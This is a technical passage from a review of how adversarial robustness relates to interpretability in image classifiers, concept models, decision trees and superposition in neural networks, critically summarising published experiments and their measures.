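The Deletion and Insertion scores both depend on how confident the network is. The ordinary ResNet-50 gave its answers an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one 0.56. If their maps are equally good, and removing the top 20% of pixels lowers the probability in a straight line to zero, the areas under their Deletion curves are 0.089 and 0.056. Lower is better for Deletion, so the robust network gets the better score. If restoring the same pixels brings the probability back in a straight line, the Insertion scores are 0.80 and 0.50, which favors the ordinary network because higher is better for Insertion.

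The measured scores show a similar pattern. Grad-CAM passed the Pointing Game equally often on the two networks, but it scored 0.115 on Deletion and 0.800 on Insertion for the first network, compared with 0.056 and 0.466 for the second. Across networks, average confidence and average Deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. The robust AlexNet had the best Deletion score of the 12 networks but ranked last on accuracy, Insertion and both localisation measures. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either Deletion or Insertion to compare networks whose confidence differs.

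Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, make the same objection and propose a different score. They divide the image into patches, delete one patch at a time and record how far the network's output for the class drops. The score is the correlation between the ranking of the patches by these drops and their ranking in the attribution map. Halving all the drops leaves their ranking unchanged, so low confidence alone brings no advantage. Before scoring, they fine-tune the network on images, half of which have a random patch missing, so that the drops don't merely reflect how unfamiliar a damaged image is. With this score, changes in network design still altered attribution quality consistently, so the influence of architecture is not just an effect of confidence.

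The ranking of attribution methods also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) scored more than 15 methods with replacements such as noise, a single colour or shuffled pixels, and found this instability in both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

This weakens one of the best-known findings of Nourelahi and colleagues, that ResNet-50 gives the best explanations on average although DenseNet-161 is more accurate. ResNet-50's average rank over the four measures was 2.25, against 2.75 for both GoogLeNet and DenseNet-161, but Insertion and Deletion make up half of that average. ResNet-50 stays first if only the localisation measures count, but the top three designs' median Pointing Game scores differ by less than half a point. No network was best on every measure, with the robust DenseNet-161 leading in the Pointing Game, the robust ResNet-50 in weakly supervised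 localisation, and an AdvProp network in accuracy.

### Mixing clean and attacked images

AdvProp was meant to improve accuracy, so it can help test whether better gradient maps require losing accuracy. The table compares the four ResNet-50 networks. The number of steps is how many the attack took in training, and the last two columns are for plain-gradient maps.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Pointing Game (%) | Weakly supervised localisation (%) |
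|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 0.4 | 64.5 | 36.5 |
| AdvProp, 1 step | 77.3 | 69.0 | 75.6 | 48.9 |
| AdvProp, 5 steps | 77.0 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 44.9 |
| Adversarial | 56.3 | 36.1 | 86.2 | 54.1 |

The AdvProp networks' gradient maps improved by between 40% and 71% as much as those of adversarially trained networks. Their accuracy rose by about a point, whereas adversarial training lowered it by 20 points. So a good part of the improvement is possible without losing accuracy.

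It is less certain whether clearer maps require a robust network. The AdvProp networks appear about twice as robust as the network trained only on attacked images, and they lose 3 to 8 points under an attack that almost completely defeats the ordinary network. But the attack took only seven steps, and a stronger one might well cause many more errors. If it did, AdvProp would be an example of a method that produces clearer maps but little robustness.

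### Transformers and vision-language models

Vision transformers work on patches of an image and have their own kind of explanation, the attention map. Many of them add a class token, an extra element that collects information from the patches and produces the answer. In each layer, several attention heads give every patch a weight, and the map shows these weights.

In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) compared the attention maps of ordinary transformers with those of transformers trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. In the ordinary DeiT-S, the heads in the last layer produced sparse maps that looked much alike. In the robust version, the maps concentrated on the object, and different heads picked out different parts of it. They saw a similar change in XCiT-S, a transformer that also uses convolutions. They judged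 the robust maps easier to read by looking at example images and did not use a score or a user study.

Even a readable attention map may not be faithful, because a weight is only half of what a patch contributes. The class token computes

$$z_{\text{cls}}=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

where aᵢ is the attention weight of patch i and vᵢ is the information taken from it. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.7 and information that would add 0.1 to the class score, and another has a weight of 0.3 and information that would add 2. They contribute 0.07 and 0.6, so the map ranks them the wrong way round. By the last layer, each position has also absorbed information from other patches, so a high weight at the position of a dog's ear need not mean that the network used the ear.

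Another experiment by Croce and Hein avoids this problem because it records what changes the output, though it too is illustrated only with examples. They let an attacker repaint one small square of the image at a time and mapped how much damage the best attack could do at each position. For the robust versions of DeiT-S, XCiT-S and ResNet-50, the most damaging positions lay on features of the object, which was not the case for the ordinary versions. The pattern was the same in the transformers and the convolutional network.

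Architecture also affects how robust a network becomes, so two robust networks of different designs can differ in their explanations partly because one is more robust. Croce and Hein changed ResNet-50 to use a first layer that divides the image into separate patches, convolutions that treat each channel separately, and GELU, a smooth replacement for ReLU, all features of newer designs. With the same short adversarial training, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.6% on clean images and from 28.1% to 35.0% under ℓ∞ attack. Under ℓ2 attack, which the training did not include, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 38.2%. Croce and Hein did not measure the effect on saliency maps.

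Vision-language models have an image encoder that may be either a transformer or a convolutional network. CLIP, the best known, turns images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and places matching pairs close together. Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, retrained its image encoder f for two passes through ImageNet, without captions, by minimising

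$$\max_{\delta}\;\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\mathbb E_z[f(x+z+\delta)]-I_x\big\|^2-h(\delta)$$

Here I_x is the original embedding of image x, z is small random noise, and h penalises large changes δ and rules out any with an ℓ∞ norm above 4/255. The encoder learns to preserve its original embeddings under attack, so it still works with CLIP's text encoder. The team chose h so that training would favour sparse gradients, by the duality between norms.

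The resulting gradient maps followed the object named in the prompt, whereas the original maps looked random and barely changed with the prompt. When Gong and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained, accuracy fell faster for the fine-tuned encoder, which suggests that its maps ranked useful pixels higher. Grad-CAM also improved, which it did not do in the convolutional networks that Nourelahi and colleagues studied. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM was noisy on the original CLIP and had room to improve, while on an ordinary ResNet-50 it already found the object 92% of the time.

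Other work on CLIP has found similar results. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) started from an image's embedding in a robust encoder and searched for a picture with a matching embedding. The search recovered pictures with the same content as the original, sometimes flipped left to right. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trained CLIP's text encoder to resist single-character changes and reports that the encoder became more interpretable.

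### Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

Robustness can also come from the architecture itself. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does:

$$|f(x)-f(z)|\le\|x-z\|$$

If the sign of such a network's score decides the class, and an image scores 0.8, then no change to the image with an ℓ2 length below 0.8 can alter the predicted class. Designers can guarantee this property by constraining every layer, whatever the training data.

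Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained networks of this kind with the loss

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\nu}[f(x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;m-y f(x))\big]$$

where μ is the distribution of images in the positive class, ν that of the negative class, and y the label, +1 or −1. The first two terms push the average scores of the classes apart. The third penalises any image whose score falls short of a margin m on the correct side.

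The limit stops a network from improving the first two terms indefinitely by multiplying its scores, because the scores of two images can differ by no more than the distance between the images. The best solution is linked to optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Serrurier and colleagues proved that at this solution the gradient points from an image towards its counterpart in the other class under the transport plan. If the classes are separated and the margin is small enough, the nearest adversarial example lies in the same direction, at a distance equal to the score. A linear classifier whose weight vector has length 1 is the simplest example of this second property, since its score is the distance to the boundary.

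In such a network, the adversarial example and the counterfactual explanation lie along the same line. Following the gradient turned a 0 into a 5 on handwritten digits and changed hair colour on portraits. On ImageNet the changed images were less clear, perhaps because it is hard to define a transport plan between every pair of its 1,000 classes.

The team compared the gradient maps of these networks with those of ordinary networks of similar design. Fidelity in the table is the correlation between the total importance of randomly chosen pixels and the drop in score when noise replaces them. Instability is 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps of nearby images.

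| Data | Fidelity: ordinary | Fidelity: 1-Lipschitz | Instability: ordinary | Instability: 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.001 | 0.156 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| CelebA (portraits) | 0.052 | 0.244 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Cat vs Dog | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Low confidence does not distort fidelity the way it distorts Deletion, because fidelity is a correlation. Fidelity may still favour these networks because their scores cannot change abruptly, so they respond more evenly to damaged pixels and the response is easier to predict from any gradient. The advantage also depended on the attribution method, since Grad-CAM on ImageNet had higher fidelity for the ordinary network (0.046 against 0.029).

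The 1-Lipschitz maps also matched the image regions that people had marked as important more closely than the maps from over 100 other networks, including a ResNet-50 trained specifically to match those regions. That agreement reflects what people look at and is little evidence of the maps' faithfulness to the network.

The 1-Lipschitz networks were less accurate and took three to six times as long to train. Their accuracy was 67% on ImageNet, against 75% for the ordinary ResNet-50, and 96% against 98% for cats and dogs. Doubling the number of parameters raised the ImageNet figure to 70%, so some of the gap may reflect limited capacity. The 1-Lipschitz networks also used a different loss function and activation function, and the comparison of fidelity and stability does not include adversarially trained networks. The experiments therefore do not show how much of the improvement comes from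 the Lipschitz limit alone, or whether adversarial training would have done as well.

### Architecture or explanation method?

The table shows roughly how much each source contributes to the variance in 80 scores published by Nourelahi and colleagues. The scores cover eight attribution methods on five architectures, each with two kinds of training. The table leaves out CAM and the AdvProp networks.

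| Source of variation | Pointing Game (%) | Weakly supervised localisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution method | 59 | 67 |
| Architecture | 8 | 7 |
| Training | 1 | 1 |
| Combinations of these | 32 | 24 |

The choice of attribution method mattered about seven to nine times as much as the choice of architecture. Most of the architecture effect came from AlexNet, the oldest design. The other four architectures averaged between 82.4% and 84.5% in the Pointing Game, while the attribution methods averaged between 70.1% and 91.4%.

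Training has almost no effect on average because it helps some methods and harms others. In the Pointing Game, the interaction between method and training accounts for 11% of the variance, compared with 2% for the interaction between architecture and training. For these networks, whether robust training improved a map depended mainly on the method used to make it. The percentages would change with different methods and networks, and all five architectures here are convolutional.

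Architecture matters more across a wider range of designs. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) used the Pointing Game to rank 13 attribution methods on each of eight ordinary networks, from ResNet-50 to several kinds of transformer. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation.

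Grad-CAM located objects much less accurately on EfficientViT-B2 than on ResNet-50. It passed the Pointing Game on 98% of images with ResNet-50 but on only 55% with EfficientViT-B2, while a randomly placed point passed on 61%. A random point did so well because the boxes covered 59% of the image on average. (Nourelahi and colleagues had excluded images whose box covered more than half.) A stricter measure is the share of the map that falls inside the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM scored 0.58 on ResNet-50 and 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2, and a random map would score 0.18.

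Stability also depended on the combination of explanation method and architecture. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location by a ratio of higher derivatives, was about as stable as Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and on Swin-B, a transformer whose patches attend only to their neighbours. On ViT-B/16, where every patch attends to every other, small disturbances typically changed the Grad-CAM++ map about eight times as much as the Grad-CAM map, and far more for a few images. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the ratio's denominator, which can approach zero when many patches influence the score at once.

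RISE, which needs only the network's outputs, was among the most stable methods on every architecture. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found the same using guaranteed bounds on how far a map can change. RISE remained highly stable on ViT-B/16, while methods based on internal activations did worse. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the most stable maps came from attention rollout on ViT-B/16. This method multiplies the attention weights of all layers together. Its maps were nearly flat and located the object about as often as a random point would. It also scored lowest of the 13 methods on one test of faithfulness, but that test did not reliably distinguish the methods, and a second test did not distinguish them at all.

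The eight networks ranged from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so some of these differences may be due to size. None was adversarially trained, so the benchmark doesn't show how robust training would change the rankings. The choice of explanation method could easily determine how much robust training appears to help. A study that used Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2 would start from a map that mostly misses the object, and might attribute a large improvement to robust training. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image, already scores 0.57 on the stricter measure for the same network without robust training, close to the best score for any network in the benchmark.

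## Are models built to be interpretable easier to attack?

In a model built to be interpretable, the explanation is part of the calculation that produces the answer, which is not true of a saliency map. A model simple enough for people to follow may also be easier to attack.

### Two ways for a concept model to fail

A concept bottleneck model identifies the bird in a photograph x in two steps. First, a neural network g gives each human-named concept a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.9 for "black wings" and 0.8 for "curved beak". A second, usually much simpler model f then works out the species from these scores alone, so the complete model is f(g(x)). For example, f might calculate

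$$s = 2\times\text{black wings} + 1\times\text{curved beak} - 1.5$$

and choose species A if s is positive and species B otherwise. Here s is 1.1, so the answer is species A. Anyone can compare the scores with the photograph, correct a wrong one and see whether the answer changes.

Only the second step is transparent, though. The network g is as opaque as any other, and small changes to the pixels can shift its scores. If an attacker lowers the score for black wings to 0.1, s falls to −0.5 and the model predicts the wrong species. If the attacker lowers the score for the curved beak to 0.1 instead, s falls only to 0.4. The model still predicts the right species, but its explanation is wrong, and this error wouldn't show up in a test of accuracy alone.

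*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks that change the concepts a model predicts without changing its final decision. The experiments used handwritten digits with 12 concepts, the CUB photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, and knee X-rays with 10 clinical concepts that the model uses to grade arthritis. A false score for bone spurs could lead to unnecessary treatment even if the overall grade stayed the same.

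The team trained g and f together (joint training), one after the other (sequential), or g first and then both (hybrid). Their defence, robust concept learning, is adversarial training against attacks on the concept scores. The table shows the percentage of targeted concepts that the attack erased. For the X-rays, whose concepts are graded rather than present or absent, it shows the percentage that changed by more than 2.

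| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Sequential | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| Hybrid | 51 | 59 | 54 |
| Robust, joint | 22 | 32 | 5 |
| Robust, hybrid | 18 | 23 | 1 |

Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training does worst because it lets concepts pick up accidental correlations with the label. But when an attack shifted all the X-ray concepts at once, the average change was larger for the sequential model (1.06) than for the joint one (0.57). Robust concept learning reduced the change to below 0.01.

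A concept model adds a way to fail because attackers can falsify its named concepts, which a black-box classifier does not have. But explaining a black box requires something like a saliency map, which attackers can also manipulate. These experiments do not show that the concept model's decisions are easier to attack than the black box's.

### How far must the concepts move?

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studies the other failure, in which wrong concept scores produce a wrong species. The model combines ResNet-18 with 312 concepts and a linear final step to distinguish 15 species from CUB. Sridhar calculates the ℓ2 distance the concept scores would have to move to change the predicted species. The defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss that rewards larger distances.

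| Strength of defence | Accuracy (%) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7 | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2 | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6 | 4,250 |
| 0.300 | 54.9 | 49 million |

The paper's abstract gives a distance of over 4,200 and an accuracy loss of 2.2%, but no single model achieved both. The model with the distance of 4,250 lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.

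The largest values also cannot be real distances between concept scores. Each of the 312 scores lies between 0 and 1, so the distance between two birds' scores is at most √312, or about 17.7. Replacing one bird's scores with those of a bird the model assigns to a different species changes the prediction, so no attack needs to move the scores further than 17.7. One possible reason the values are too large is that the paper's main formula makes all the losing species tie exactly, which can take a much larger change than an attack needs.

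Sridhar reports no accuracy under attack for the photographs, only two example pictures in which the attack changed the undefended model's answer but not the defended model's. Sridhar also does not compare these models with a black box, whose last hidden layer also contains numbers that an attacker could shift. The paper therefore gives no estimate of how much the concept layer reduces robustness.

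*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) studies models that classify images in two steps. A neural network first recognises attributes such as colour and shape. A probabilistic circuit, which transparently represents how attributes and classes occur together, then computes the class probabilities. Assuming that the attributes are independent once the image is known, Chen and Zhao proved that an attack cannot shift the class probabilities more than it shifts the attribute probabilities, so the circuit may pass on an error but does not amplify it.

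The model can even correct errors if the classes differ in enough attributes. Suppose a no-entry sign is red, round and slashed, and every other sign differs from it in at least three attributes. If an attack makes the colour look blue, the attributes still match the no-entry sign more closely than any other. In general, if classes differ in at least d attributes, the model can correct up to (d − 1)/2 wrong ones, rounded down. Chen and Zhao built this rule into a second version of their model and tested both versions on images of five digits, chosen so that different classes differed in all five. Under an attack on one digit with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.11, the plain version's accuracy fell below 40%, while the error-correcting version's stayed above 80%. Both were over 99% accurate on unaltered images.

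On real traffic signs, the two versions performed about the same, and their advantage over other concept models shrank as the attack budget grew. An attack on one attribute often damaged others because the network had learned, for instance, to use a sign's shape to judge its colour. Adversarial training reduced this effect. The attacks targeted the attributes, so attacking the final class directly might do more harm.

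### Decision trees and the distance between classes

A decision tree has no opaque network in front of it. It compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a label. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, asked when such a tree can be accurate, robust and small at once. They call a dataset r-separated if every two examples x and x′ with different labels satisfy

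$$\|x-x'\|_\infty \ge 2r$$

which means that at least one feature differs by 2r or more.

Suppose a dataset has one feature, with "no" examples at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and "yes" examples at 0.7 and 0.8. The closest opposite examples are 0.4 apart, so r is 0.2. A tree that answers "yes" from 0.5 upwards classifies every example correctly, and no change smaller than 0.2 alters an answer. A tree with a threshold of 0.31 would be just as accurate on these examples, but raising 0.3 by 0.01 would change its answer. Both trees are equally easy to read, and the second is fragile because training put its threshold so close to a "no" example.

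With many features, separation no longer guarantees a small tree. Moshkovitz and colleagues proved that r-separated data with d features between −1 and 1 always allow an accurate tree at most 6d/r questions deep, but such a tree can have exponentially many branches. In their worst case, every feature is −1 or 1, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd. Examples with different labels are as far apart as possible, but a tree with accuracy 0.5 + γ must have a size of at least γ2ᵈ. With 20 features and 90% accuracy, that is more than 400,000.

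A small robust model needs a stronger condition, linear separation with a margin. There must be feature weights w, with absolute values that add up to 1, such that

$$y\,(w\cdot x)\ge\gamma$$

for every example x with label y, either +1 or −1. Some single threshold question then beats guessing by about γ/2, and a number of questions proportional to 1/γ² is enough for high accuracy. The resulting model is a risk score, which adds points for each condition that holds and answers "yes" if the total is high enough. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat it as a special decision tree that asks the same question at every branch of a given level.

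To make the risk score robust, the algorithm shifts every feature of each training example by τ towards the opposite class. The features are oriented so that raising one never lowers the score, which makes this shift the worst possible change within an ℓ∞ budget of τ. A model that classifies the shifted example correctly therefore also resists every other change to that example within the budget. This is a form of adversarial training that computes the worst attack exactly.

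The study checked these conditions on 13 tabular datasets. Eight were r-separated without removing any examples, but in two of those the closest examples with opposite labels were less than 0.001 apart on features scaled from 0 to 1. Only one dataset, on mushrooms, was linearly separated as it stood. The others required removing between 3% and 35% of the examples, and even then only four had a margin above 0.1. One of the four, a bank marketing dataset, required removing 10% of its examples. Only 11% of its customers had opened an account, so a model that always answered "no" would already be right about 89% of them.

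The algorithm still worked on data that did not meet its conditions. The table compares its models with ordinary trees and trees trained for robustness by an earlier method. Size is the number of questions or scoring terms, and distance is how far an input had to move, in the ℓ∞ norm, to change the answer.

| Data | Model | Size | Accuracy (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | ordinary tree | 20.3 | 76 | 0.23 |
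| | robust tree | 13.6 | 79 | 0.31 |
| | robust risk score | 9.5 | 82 | 0.32 |
| Ionosphere | ordinary tree | 11.3 | 89 | 0.15 |
| | robust tree | 8.6 | 92 | 0.25 |
| | robust risk score | 6.8 | 86 | 0.28 |
| Spambase | ordinary tree | 153.9 | 92 | 0.00 |
| | robust tree | 72.3 | 87 | 0.04 |
| | robust risk score | 5.6 | 79 | 0.05 |

Robust training made the trees smaller on 11 of the 13 datasets and did not make them easier to attack on any dataset. For these trees, robustness and interpretability mostly improved together, and any loss was in accuracy. On a diabetes dataset, the robust risk score was only 65% accurate, the same as always choosing the more common class.

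The problem is worse for features that are either 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.5, any change smaller than 0.5 is harmless, but these features can only change by 1. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses attacks that flip whole features in rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules in which the first matching rule decides. Suppose each rule tests one feature and the first rule answers "no". Every case the list correctly classifies as "yes" did not match the first rule, so flipping the one feature that rule tests changes the answer to "no", however accurate the list is.

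Hsu and colleagues conclude that a single simple model is fragile unless the data satisfy strong assumptions. But a task often has many simple models of nearly equal accuracy, and an attack on one may fail on another. An operator who detects an attack on one decision tree can switch to another without retraining. On COMPAS, more varied collections of trees kept higher accuracy under attack, though they also revealed more about the training data.

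### Models that compare inputs with examples

Prototype models explain a decision by pointing to stored examples that the input resembles. The simplest kind gives an input the label of its nearest prototype, so the distances to the prototypes guarantee that small enough changes won't alter the label. If the nearest prototype of the right class is 1.0 away and the nearest of any other class is 1.6 away, a change of length less than 0.3 cannot change the label. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) cites work that uses nearest-prototype models to certify robustness quickly and provably.

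ProtoPNet, a prototype model for images, compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images in a deep network's feature space, where patches that look different to a person can be close together. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) shows that an attacker can make ProtoPNet find a prototype almost anywhere in a picture, for example a bird's-head prototype on the bird's stomach. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 more than halved the attack's success rate but considerably reduced accuracy. As in concept models, the vulnerability is in the network that computes the human-readable quantities.

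### Interpretability or ordinary training?

In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) compared a concept model with black boxes for rating emotion in music. The concept model rated seven musical qualities, such as dissonance, and computed eight emotion ratings from them. To control for architecture, the study included a black box with the same seven-unit layer but no training on the musical qualities. The concept model was much more robust than the ordinary black boxes and about as robust as adversarially trained ones.

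However, the concept model also had more training data. It learned from 5,000 excerpts labelled with musical qualities, while the black-box models used only the 360 excerpts with emotion ratings. The adversarial training was light too, using attacked examples only in every fifth pass through the data.

Which model looks more robust can also depend on the kind of attack. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a concept model and a standard classifier with the same ResNet-50 backbone on pictures from an image generator. The concept model was more robust to attacks that changed the generator's random input, but less robust to attacks that changed the concepts used to generate the picture. However, changing a bird's concepts can produce a picture of another species, so a changed prediction is not always a mistake.

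To separate the effect of interpretability from that of training, an experiment needs to compare a concept model with a black box that has the same layers, training one copy of each ordinarily and another adversarially. Adversarial training should remove the concept model's greater vulnerability to attack if ordinary training causes it, but not if the restriction to concepts does.

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, compared concept models with a black box on CUB and on handwritten digits. With ordinary training on CUB, the black box was more accurate on unaltered images and under the weakest attacks, but the sequential concept model was ahead by 10.7 percentage points at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005. After adversarial training, the black box led by about 9 points and was also more robust to budgets and attacks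 not used in training. On the digits, it led only slightly after adversarial training.

The concept models' decisions were not especially fragile under ordinary training, but on the bird photographs they gained less from adversarial training than the black box did. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that this is because the black box can adapt its features freely, whereas a concept model has to work with a fixed list of concepts. If they are right, this is a drawback of interpretability that depends on the data. But part of the gap may come from the black box's higher accuracy on unaltered photographs.

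The fragility of the concepts themselves depends more on training. When Sinha and colleagues changed only the training of a concept bottleneck model, the share of bird concepts that an attacker could erase fell from 66% to 23%. They did not compare the model with a black box, and Rasheed and colleagues did not use training aimed at the concepts, so it is unknown whether such training would close the nine-point gap.

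## Are the internal workings of robust networks easier to understand?

Saliency maps and concept scores leave most of a network's calculation unexplained. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the calculation in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or a name in a sentence. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together perform a task.

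Single neurons may be hard to interpret because several features share them, which is called superposition. Superposition could also explain why networks are easy to attack. If it causes both problems, making a network robust should also separate its features and make its inner workings easier to understand.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must store three features, A, B and C, with strengths a, b and c between 0 and 1. It can give each feature a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across both neurons, and space the directions 120 degrees apart:

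$$A=(1,\,0)\qquad B=(-0.5,\;0.87)\qquad C=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The layer's activity is the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The next layer reads feature A by multiplying this activity by A's direction, which gives

$$\text{reading of }A = a-0.5\,b-0.5\,c$$

If only B is present, at full strength, the reading of A is −0.5. A ReLU unit turns this into 0, so B does not cause a false reading of A. This works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

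An attacker can make features that share neurons occur together. If A is fully present and the attacker raises B and C by 0.2 each, the reading of A falls from 1 to 0.8, even though the attacker did not change A. In a layer with a neuron for each feature, raising B and C would not affect the reading of A.

The leak grows with the number of features. Suppose the reading of A picks up a tenth of each of 100 other features, sometimes added and sometimes subtracted. On ordinary inputs, few of these features are active, and their contributions partly cancel. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.05 can choose the directions so that the contributions add up, shifting the reading by 0.05 × (1 + 100 × 0.1) = 0.55. Without superposition, the same attacker could shift it by only 0.05. Under an ℓ2 budget, superposition increases the largest possible shift by a factor of only about 1.4. The same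 dual norms that measure the damage to a linear classifier also measure the largest shift in the reading of a feature inside the network.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress artificial features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. When features were often active, the networks stored only the most important ones, each in its own dimension. When features were rarer, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition, and arranged them in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Vulnerability to ℓ2 attacks more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

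The team also tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as large as the input. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it.

### Does superposition cause the weakness?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 neurons. Making the features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability to attack, with a dip where the features formed opposite pairs, so that each interfered with only one other.

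Making features rarer also changes the data, so Gorton and Lewis then compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the same data. The robust networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair the paper examines closely, the average interference between features was about half as strong. Robust networks were often harder to attack than their amount of superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

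A more direct test is to remove superposition altogether. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built a task in which each input contains separate evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. This let them check whether an attack had fooled the network or changed the correct answer. The network was vulnerable when it had fewer dimensions than classes, and the attacks closely matched the directions the team had calculated from the overlaps between features. When it had as many dimensions as classes, it gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any perturbation budget tested.

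The same team trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects, such as how the scores for horse and ship changed when an attack turned a truck into a car. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes. It fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions, yet attacks still succeeded. Overlap between class directions is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but it is not the only weakness. Superposition in the transformers' earlier layers may account for some of the remaining attacks, but the study did not measure it.

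Networks can work well on ordinary data despite this weakness because such data rarely combine features in the most harmful way. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) draws the same distinction for layers that compute with features in superposition. The laws that make such layers reliable hold on average over randomly chosen sets of active features but fail when an adversary chooses the set.

### Measuring superposition in trained networks

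Nobody knows the true features of a trained image classifier or language model, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that takes a layer's N activations h, turns them into a longer list of feature strengths z, and tries to rebuild h from that list:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z$$

Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

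The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most feature strengths at zero. Another version keeps only a fixed number of the largest strengths. If the method works, each remaining feature has a recognisable meaning, even though the neurons do not.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on pretrained ImageNet ResNet18 networks that differed in the ℓ2 budget used for adversarial training. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks' activations vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if each of those dimensions held as many features as before.

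Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features instead. They add up each autoencoder feature's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives its share pᵢ. From these shares they calculate the number of effective features F, and then the superposition ψ in a layer of N neurons:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad \psi=\frac{F}{N}$$

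Four features with equal shares of the activation count as four effective features (F = 4), so in a layer of two neurons ψ is 2. If one feature has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6 and ψ is 1.3. A ψ above 1 means the layer holds more features than it could store without interference. In toy networks, where the correct value is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with that value.

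Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered ψ only in some networks. It should always lower ψ if superposition is what makes networks vulnerable.

| Network and task | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | rose, by up to 100% |
| Small networks, ten classes | fell, by up to 60% |
| One hidden layer, 8 units | fell, whatever the number of classes |
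| One hidden layer, 512 units | rose, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | fell, by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | rose, up to fourfold |

Adversarial training tended to add features in networks with more capacity than the task needed and remove them in networks with little unused capacity. Narrowing ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width eliminated the increase in its late layers. There were exceptions, and with three classes, mild adversarial training often raised the count while stronger training lowered it. The statistical analysis also pooled clean and attacked images. Gorton and Lewis found that attacked images activated up to 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean ones, so some of the measured increase may come from the attacks themselves.

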